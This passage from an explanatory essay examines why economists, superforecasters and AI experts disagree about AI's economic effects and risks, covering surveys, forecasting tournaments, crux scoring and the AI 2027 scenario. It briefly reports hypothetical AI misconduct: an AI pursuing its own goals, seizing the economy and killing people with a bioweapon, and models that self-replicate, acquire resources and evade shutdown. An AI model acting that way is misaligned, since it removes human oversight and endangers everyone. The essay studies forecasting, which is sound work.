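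Disagreement about AI progress also can't matter much among people who all think that progress has little effect on growth. These economists expect growth in 2025–2029 to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. If half of them were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it would not happen, that disagreement would add about 0.25 to the variance, still less than the 0.36 from disagreement within scenarios. The result could be very different in a group with many people who expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth. The survey had few such people, and the researchers capped growth at 10% a year when they combined the distributions, to stop extreme forecasts from dominating.

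The calculation also uses only two scenarios, rapid and not rapid, because respondents gave full ranges only for their unconditional and rapid-progress forecasts. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. Economists were deeply divided on this, and the middle half of them gave slow progress a probability between 16.8% and 60%. But their growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, so correcting the error would probably shift only about 1% of the total variance to disagreement about progress. That is several times the 0.3% now assigned to it, but still far below 16.1%.

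The word "effects" is also too narrow, because some of the disagreement within scenarios probably has little to do with AI. About two thirds of the economists' disagreement about growth within scenarios, and about four fifths of their disagreement about participation in 2050, arises when progress is not rapid. This is partly because they think rapid progress is unlikely, so the calculation gives it little weight. But some of this disagreement is probably about immigration, ageing or trade, which would divide economists even without AI. The results therefore support the claim that economists disagree more about the economy than about AI progress, but are weaker evidence that they disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI.

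The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Suppose two economists both assume rapid progress until then, but one expects AI to stop improving in 2031 and the other expects superintelligence by 2040. Their growth forecasts for 2045–2049 may differ because they disagree about AI, but the calculation would treat this as disagreement about economic effects. For all five outcomes the researchers analysed, disagreement within scenarios accounts for a larger share of the variance at the later date. This could be due to different views of AI progress after 2030 or to the extra time for economic effects to build up, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

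The earlier growth forecasts avoid this problem, but they end at the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. An AI system that first fits the rapid scenario in December 2030 cannot raise growth before January 2030. Respondents who accepted the same scenario may therefore have assumed different arrival dates for its capabilities. A survey could avoid both problems by asking about growth from 2031 to 2035, or by describing what AI can do at several dates up to 2050.

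Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted the scenarios differently, since each covers both intellectual work and robotics. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in intellectual work and slower progress in robotics. The researchers think this consistency limits the problem.

Stronger support comes from LEAP, which asked its own panel a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but both groups had the same median growth forecast for 2025–2029, 2.5%. LEAP's computer scientists gave rapid progress a slightly lower chance, 15%, but expected growth of 5% in those years if it happened, compared with the economists' 3%. In this case, the two professions clearly disagree about how AI would affect the economy.

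### Published estimates in a common unit

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists and technologists would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI would be able to do. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

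The forecasts differ partly because they use different units. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked). Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that productivity and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than they would be without AI.

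Arnon's number looks the largest of the three because it is the total gain by 2035. Spread over ten years, it comes to about 0.15 points a year. The same projection includes a gain of 3.7% by 2075 and a peak contribution of 0.2 points in 2032, and Karger and colleagues describe the effect as less than 0.04 points a year in the long run. Anyone quoting Arnon can make the effect sound large or tiny by choosing among these figures.

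Acemoglu's figure needs a different conversion because when total factor productivity rises, firms usually invest more as well, which raises labour productivity further. Cunningham reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply by about 1.5 to allow for this, which turns Acemoglu's 0.07 into roughly 0.1.

At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which machines can do all work within 20 years and output grows by 18% a year. In a model from Epoch AI, the world economy is growing by 30% a year by 2035. The table subtracts ordinary growth of 2% from the first figure and 3% from the second. It also includes Karger and colleagues' survey, in which economists forecast labour productivity growth of 3.2% a year for 2025–2029 with rapid AI progress and 2.0% with slow progress.

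| Estimate | Scenario assumed | Added growth, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI affects 4.6% of all tasks within ten years | About 0.1 |
| Arnon | AI affects 10–15% of the economy, and firms adopt it about as fast as past technologies | About 0.15 |
| OECD | AI cuts the cost of the tasks it helps with by about 30%; adoption varies | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Economists surveyed | AI surpasses people at most tasks by the end of 2030 | 1.2 |
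| Korinek and Suh | AI can do all tasks within 20 years | About 16 |
| Epoch AI's model | Massive investment in computing power automates a growing share of tasks | About 27 by 2035 |

The comparison is approximate because the last two rows are for total output and the others are for labour productivity or close to it. The conversion brings Arnon's and Acemoglu's estimates close together, but the highest estimate is still more than 200 times the lowest. The surveyed economists assume far more capable AI than the OECD does, yet their forecast falls within the OECD's range.

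Forecasts of explosive growth often omit the time span, which can matter as much as the unit. If annual growth rose steadily from 3% to 30% over ten years, the economy would end up about 4.5 times as large, compared with almost 14 times after ten years at 30%. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advising people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and interprets this as growth of 100% a year. But the quotation gives no doubling time, and two doublings in a decade would require only about 15% growth a year.

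The scenarios in the table partly support Cunningham. Acemoglu did not analyse AI that can do every job, and Karger and colleagues accept that sceptics and optimists often agree about the economic mechanisms but apply them to different AI systems. A simple calculation can test how much of the gap between forecasts comes from this difference in AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its model growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. If Acemoglu's estimate, which assumes 4.6% of tasks, is scaled up in proportion to 30%, the total gain over ten years is about 4.6%, or less than half a percentage point a year. Even if AI did those tasks for free, instead of cutting their labour costs by 27%, the gain would be only about 1.6 points a year.

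A large gap remains even when both sides assume the same share of automated tasks, because their economic models differ. Acemoglu's method adds up small savings and was not designed for automation on this scale. In Epoch AI's model, investment in computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. The result also depends on how much the tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest. Cunningham quotes another figure from the same model, 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated.

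Acemoglu's 4.6% is a joint forecast. He multiplies the 20% of tasks that AI could affect by the 23% of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years. The first number depends mostly on capability and the second mostly on cost and adoption, so a critic who calls the result too low should specify which number is wrong. The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* similarly combines the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption into one core dispute.

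Cunningham was also explaining a different disagreement from the one Karger and colleagues studied. He compared published forecasts, some of which assume full automation and others modest improvements to office work. Karger and colleagues asked a group of mostly moderate forecasters to consider the same three scenarios. Cunningham's explanation fits the contrast between Acemoglu and Korinek better than the differences among the 69 economists.

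### What would follow from much faster AI progress

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to study a different chain of events, in which AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates and society changes drastically. Their pilot study had only 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters.

The researchers defined a threefold acceleration in terms of "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The acceleration would occur if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. To decide when models with different algorithms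 perform equally well, forecasters had to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. METR concludes that seeing such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. But when participants assumed instead that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

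The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

As in the larger survey, participants may have interpreted the condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. A participant who pictures AGI and one who pictures better chatbots still partly disagree about capabilities, even though both accept the definition. Participants also disagreed about effects. In their written explanations, superforecasters doubted that even AGI would change energy use so drastically, given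 the technical and physical obstacles and the likelihood that people would intervene.

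## Tournaments and paired debates: what disagreement remains once terms are fixed

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether people who accept the same scenario make different forecasts because they haven't heard each other's reasons. In 2022 it ran a tournament that paid forecasters to persuade one another, and in 2023 it had people who disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI argue for eight weeks. Both projects gave participants written rules for settling the questions, but neither produced much agreement.

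### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar and the institute count 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, only some of whom specialised in AI. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team summarised its members' main arguments.

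Rewards for accuracy are little use for a question about 2100, because nobody could collect for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) explains that a forecaster has to understand the other group's most persuasive arguments to predict its answers.

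Few participants changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Yet the most and least worried forecasters agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

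One question was whether, before 2100, world output in some year would exceed 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. This wording excludes a rebound, such as an 18% rise after a war had cut output by 20%. Asterisk reports that the median superforecaster started at 5% and finished at 2.5%, while the median AI expert stayed at 25%. After months of discussion, the experts' figure had risen from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

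The superforecasters expected AI to become very capable. The table gives their median answers to four questions. The third question comes from a survey the institute ran after the tournament.

| Event | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which it must pass for human | Even chance by 2060 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
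| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| World output jumps by more than 15% in a year | 2.75% by 2100 |

A superforecaster with typical views on both questions could therefore have said that AGI would probably arrive this century and that explosive growth almost certainly would not occur. The Bostrom question also leaves room for interpretation because it makes him the judge without specifying a standard. Two people with the same view of the technology could give different answers because they disagree about how Bostrom would judge it.

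The experts' 25% is weaker evidence than the contrast with 2.5% suggests. In Hadshar's breakdown, it is the median of just five AI specialists, and experts from all fields gave 19%. In the later survey, 23 AI specialists gave a median of 5%, compared with 3% for 78 superforecasters. The same survey included a question about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same jump in output, and here the specialists gave 15% and the superforecasters 3.8%. Any jump by 2070 is also a jump by 2100, so the figure for 2100 should have been at least as high, but the specialists' was a third as high. The name "transformative AI" may have influenced them more than the definition did. Depending on the question and the sample, the specialists' figure ranged from less than twice the superforecasters' to ten times as high.

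Participants offered several explanations for why they hadn't persuaded each other. One recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Others blamed the comment threads, or team loyalties that made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

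### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The institute's second project gave people that time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers expected the concerned participants to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

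The researchers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how far apart experts are in general. They also looked for people who could present their side well, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change them. The sceptics also did background reading and questioned specialists in AI risk.

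The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors rebuilt. The definition is precise, but a collapse could not be confirmed until the million years had passed.

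The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups did not understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the long run, or had different views of the world in general.

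They found moderate evidence against the first. At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that killing every human would be hard and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out the first claim on that group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

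Asterisk says participants summarised the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but the researchers asked participants only for a general opinion of the other group, not directly whether that group had understood. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were not.

### How the study scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger matter in dispute. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have a known answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes per question on 33 of them and about an hour per question on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event it described was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk that each person's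 answers implied if the event did not happen.

One score, the "value of information", measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Riley saw a 20% chance that, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) would say that their own estimates had halved. If that happened, Riley's estimate would fall to 15%. If not, it would rise to about 33.8%, since (0.2 × 15) + (0.8 × 33.75) = 30.

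The score averages the two changes, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers used a logarithmic scale because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. They then compared each score with the maximum, which is the score of a perfect crux that would reveal whether the catastrophe was going to happen. Riley's crux scored 2.4% of that maximum. Each person's best crux typically scored only about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

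A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. One of the best scores came from asking whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the answers of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

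| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if there is one | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there is none | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers weighted the two outcomes using a probability of about 22%, which is between Blake's and Yael's. The expected gap is then (0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2), or about 21.6 percentage points, roughly one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. Nearly all the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less concerned if years passed without such a finding. If METR did find these abilities, the gap in percentage points would grow.

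The arithmetic also explains why strong cruxes are rare. Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by Yael's probabilities, average 22.9%, which was Yael's starting forecast. The gap narrows only because Blake considers the finding less likely than Yael does. Two people who agree on the chance of a near-term event cannot expect its outcome to bring them closer, and the tournament's forecasters had agreed about much of the near future. A nearly perfect crux requires people to disagree about the near-term event. In the study's invented example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40% only because they disagree about how likely AI is to cause explosive growth by 2030. Both would put the risk at 90% if it did and below 1% if it did not.

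The real groups had different cruxes. The concerned group's strongest included Riley's question about alignment researchers, war between major powers and the METR finding. The sceptics' strongest was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of extinction risk to at least 5%, followed by whether a technology able to kill everyone was likely to exist by 2100. The median sceptic would not have revised their forecast at all if the alignment researchers had changed their minds.

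This probably has more to do with what each group doubted than with loyalty. The concerned participants mostly assumed that AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous, and wanted to know whether anyone could control it. If a panel of experts agreed that there was a theoretical solution to alignment, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would drop from 25% to 2%. The sceptics doubted that AI would seek power or be able to kill everybody, and they wanted demonstrations, so the panel's agreement would leave their median at 0.1%.

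Economic growth, often treated as a central question about AI, was a poor crux. Faster American growth by 2030 would not have changed the median risk estimate in either group. World growth above 15% in some year before 2070 mattered more to the concerned group. That group gave it a 43% chance, compared with the sceptics' 2%. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, because it would be a sign of powerful AI. Eight thought it would make one less likely, because it would suggest that people could control such AI. Four thought it would make no difference.

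Each group had 11 people, so much of the ranking of cruxes could be due to chance. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering the possibility that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe rose to 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Some had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the study because of the political response.

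### Longer time spans and a wider range of harms

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years, but that question also covered more kinds of harm. Besides extinction, it included AI causing the population to fall by half or average well-being to fall below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of these would happen. The columns do not add up to exactly 100% because the figures are medians.

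| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of serious harm over the whole period at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100, by which time the concerned group expected it to be nearly over.

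The wider range of harms and the longer period had different effects. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. Adding the milder harms but keeping the 2100 deadline cut the ratio to less than five but widened the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap fell to 10 points only with the longer period.

The two groups also had different harms in mind. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics were more worried that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse, giving this a 4% chance compared with the concerned group's 2%. So although their totals over a thousand years were similar, the groups disagreed about when the harm would happen and what kind it would be, and someone planning for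 the next decade needs to know both. Participants also stressed how speculative these answers were. Most evidence that people can forecast well comes from questions that cover no more than two years.

Fixing the terms helped locate the groups' disagreement but did not remove it. The sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought robots would lag behind, some important tasks would still need people, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

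### Prior beliefs and other explanations

Asterisk attributes this persistent disagreement to weak arguments on both sides, which leave people relying on the beliefs they started with. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the idea precise:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false

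Suppose an argument for explosive growth is twice as likely to look convincing if such growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who finds it convincing and started at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) should move to 40% (2 to 3). Someone who started at 2.5% (1 to 39) should move to about 5% (2 to 39). Both have responded correctly to the same argument, and they still disagree. To move the second person to 25%, the argument would have to be 13 times as likely to look convincing if the claim were true as if it were false. Moving someone from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would take a ratio of about 200.

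Asterisk admits that this explanation is circular if a weak argument just means one that fails to persuade, so it looks at the arguments themselves. One example is a 2026 model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Growth in the model passes 20% and heads towards infinity under some assumptions but stays ordinary under others. A reader who does not know which assumptions are right has little reason to change their mind.

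*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start with identical beliefs, and who all know each other's current probabilities, cannot disagree. People who go on disagreeing must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Different starting beliefs are again an obvious possibility, but so is imperfect reasoning.

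Others trace the disagreement to more specific causes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes it largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks in production seriously limit growth. AI Frontiers traces the differences between growth forecasts to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. These accounts are compatible with Asterisk's as long as there is little evidence on bottlenecks, because people then have to rely on what they already believe. They imply that better data could reduce the disagreement even if more debate would not. Asterisk's evidence also fits its title imperfectly, because most of the sceptics in the two projects were superforecasters, not economists.

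Selection probably played a part too. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Incentives were also weak, since the second project paid participants by the hour and nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100. Some participants may also have been reluctant to change their minds. One commenter on the study argued that people who work on AI safety would have to give up the belief that their work is among the most important in history, whereas a superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2% would give up very little.

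Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise a broader difference in how the groups reason about change. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. A participant called Teshi noticed that this difference affected the arithmetic. Sceptics listed the steps that would lead to extinction and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The result depends on which outcome a person assumes will happen by default, though neither method is wrong in itself. The sceptics left the argument behind the second method out of their summaries.

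Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had somewhat more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could learn from the results. The AI participants had only arguments and background reading, apart from the news about GPT-4, which changed several minds.

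## Written scenarios: what a dated story makes clear and what readers take from it

A dated story about the future can also show where people disagree, because readers can point to the step they doubt. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superintelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published online in April 2025. Such a story can describe the scenario, the impact and the time span in far more detail than a survey question can. It rarely states a probability, though, and some readers of *AI 2027* assumed a much higher one than its writers held.

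### Illustrating, forecasting and testing plans

A scenario can illustrate one way things might go, forecast how they will most likely go, or belong to a set that planners use to test their plans.

| Use | What the writer claims | A good objection |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrating one path | Events could go this way | One of the steps is impossible or contradicts another |
| Forecasting the likeliest path | Events will probably go more like this than like any other story | A different path is likelier |
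| Testing plans against a set | A good plan should cope with all of these futures | The set leaves out a future that would ruin the plan |

"That probably won't happen" is a reasonable reply to a forecast but a poor one to a scenario in a test set, because planners also need to prepare for unlikely events.

*AI 2027* is both an illustration and a forecast. On its website, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it their "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy, but they also describe it as one of many possible futures. It has two endings, and they wrote the happier one partly to show what success might look like.

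The five scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, are meant for testing plans. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. To build them, the Centre listed 25 factors that could change important decisions, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question was whether AI could speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The answers could be combined in 512 ways. The researchers discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest by similarity.

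Precise definitions helped the researchers spot contradictions. For instance, if an American company is at least a year ahead of every rival, the United States can't be less than a year ahead of China. They also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered such futures plausible but less useful to policymakers, so the share of grim scenarios in the set is not the probability of a grim outcome.

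*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a similar set from the British Government Office for Science, also gives no likelihoods. It originally treated adoption and job losses as a single uncertainty, but separated them in 2026 to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. Two of the five scenarios now have the same level of AI capability but very different labour markets. In "Augmented Growth", people remain involved in most tasks and many new kinds of job appear. In "Transformation Economy", AI pushes people out of most tasks. A ministry planning to retrain office workers can test its plan against both scenarios, since the plan might work well in the first but prepare people for jobs that no longer exist in the second.

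The forum post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenario planning because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions about AI. Planners can look for a policy that works in several futures without first agreeing on which future is most likely. If no policy works in all of them, planners still need some idea of the probabilities.

### What AI 2027 predicted and how its authors wrote it

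In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that gets better and better at programming and speeds up AI research. By early 2027 its AI has almost fully automated programming, and China steals the model. The AI then improves itself, going from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. Along the way, staff notice signs that it has goals of its own, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on, the AI gradually takes control of the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain pauses briefly and switches to a safer design, which works.

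In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter scenario than its sequel, *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That reputation helped the sequel find readers. In Jasmine Sun's interview with him on jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo estimated that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year.

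AI 2027 was written one period at a time until the story reached an ending. The team then scrapped the draft and started again. When they got to 2027, they paused to play war games, in which participants acted as governments and companies, and used some of what happened as inspiration. More than 100 people commented on one draft, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The authors were much surer of some parts of the story than of others. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that they tried to choose the likeliest option for the main points, such as how involved the government would become, and then filled in details that they considered unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI specific goals, and thought the ones they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. J. D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election in the story, but Kokotajlo told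 Sun that they were not at all confident Vance would even run. The story presents these guesses in the same tone as its projections of computing power, which rest on much more research.

The year in the title was also something of a compromise. When the authors began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors kept 2027, which nearly all of them still considered close to the most likely year. Lifland told AXRP that changing the dates throughout the story would have been a lot of work.

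A story can show more clearly than a list of medians how long one milestone takes to follow another. In early 2026, Lifland's median was 2032 for AI that could automate programming and 2035 for AGI. Subtracting one from the other suggests a gap of three years, but Lifland's median for the gap was only about 1.25 years. The figures are consistent because either step could take far longer than expected, and those slow futures push the second median later. *AI 2027* clearly depicts a fast takeoff.

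### Press reports of a delay

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported on the authors' new forecasting model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In a correction on 27 January, the AI Futures Project listed several mistakes in the coverage. One was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a date from the new model.

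The group had obtained that date by giving every assumption in the model its middle value, which can produce a different date from the median of many runs with varying assumptions. The date was neither the new median nor the new most likely year. The result on the website also used Lifland's assumptions, but the newspapers attributed it to Kokotajlo.

The error was still appearing in October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved the median from 2027 to 2034. A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic both times, as in the first three rows below.

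| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median according to Voss | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The newspapers were right that the authors had become less confident of an early date, but the mismatched figures made the change look much bigger than it was.

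The AI Futures Project admitted that the comparison was "tricky" because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the group added a note to the story's website explaining that 2027 was the mode and that the medians were later. The group also changed its forecasting website to show results from Kokotajlo's assumptions by default.

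Some readers had made a similar mistake on their own. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog said that Kokotajlo had "told everyone there's a year left", or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and pointed out that the authors' medians were later than 2027. The commenter replied that many other people also thought the authors were highly confident about 2027, and suggested putting an up-to-date forecast on the front page. Lifland has since acknowledged that the title was one reason people focused on the year. Kokotajlo had the impression that most readers understood the story as one possibility among many, but nobody appears to have surveyed them.

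### The authors' later forecasts

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the task lengths METR measures were growing faster than they had expected. In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again.

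The biggest change came in November, after METR's report on how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the others had expected it later. They based the new estimates on several methods, whose central dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

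Anyone who believed the reports of a delay to 2034 would find this reversal very surprising. Kokotajlo's actual median had moved by about two and a half years, and the new evidence more than reversed that change. The two sets of forecasts are not quite comparable, because the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and it was unclear whether the January dates did too.

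### Scoring the story against events

Because *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, people can check its predictions against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. Its overall estimate in February 2026 was that real progress had been about 65% as fast.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
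|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over the next American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall score depends on how the scorer combines such results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors first combined the predictions on each subject and then averaged across subjects. Giving every prediction equal weight would have raised the score to 75%, and the median prediction scored 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from around October 2025, found that events were about one month behind the story. The story was then six months old, so events had moved at about 83% of its pace.

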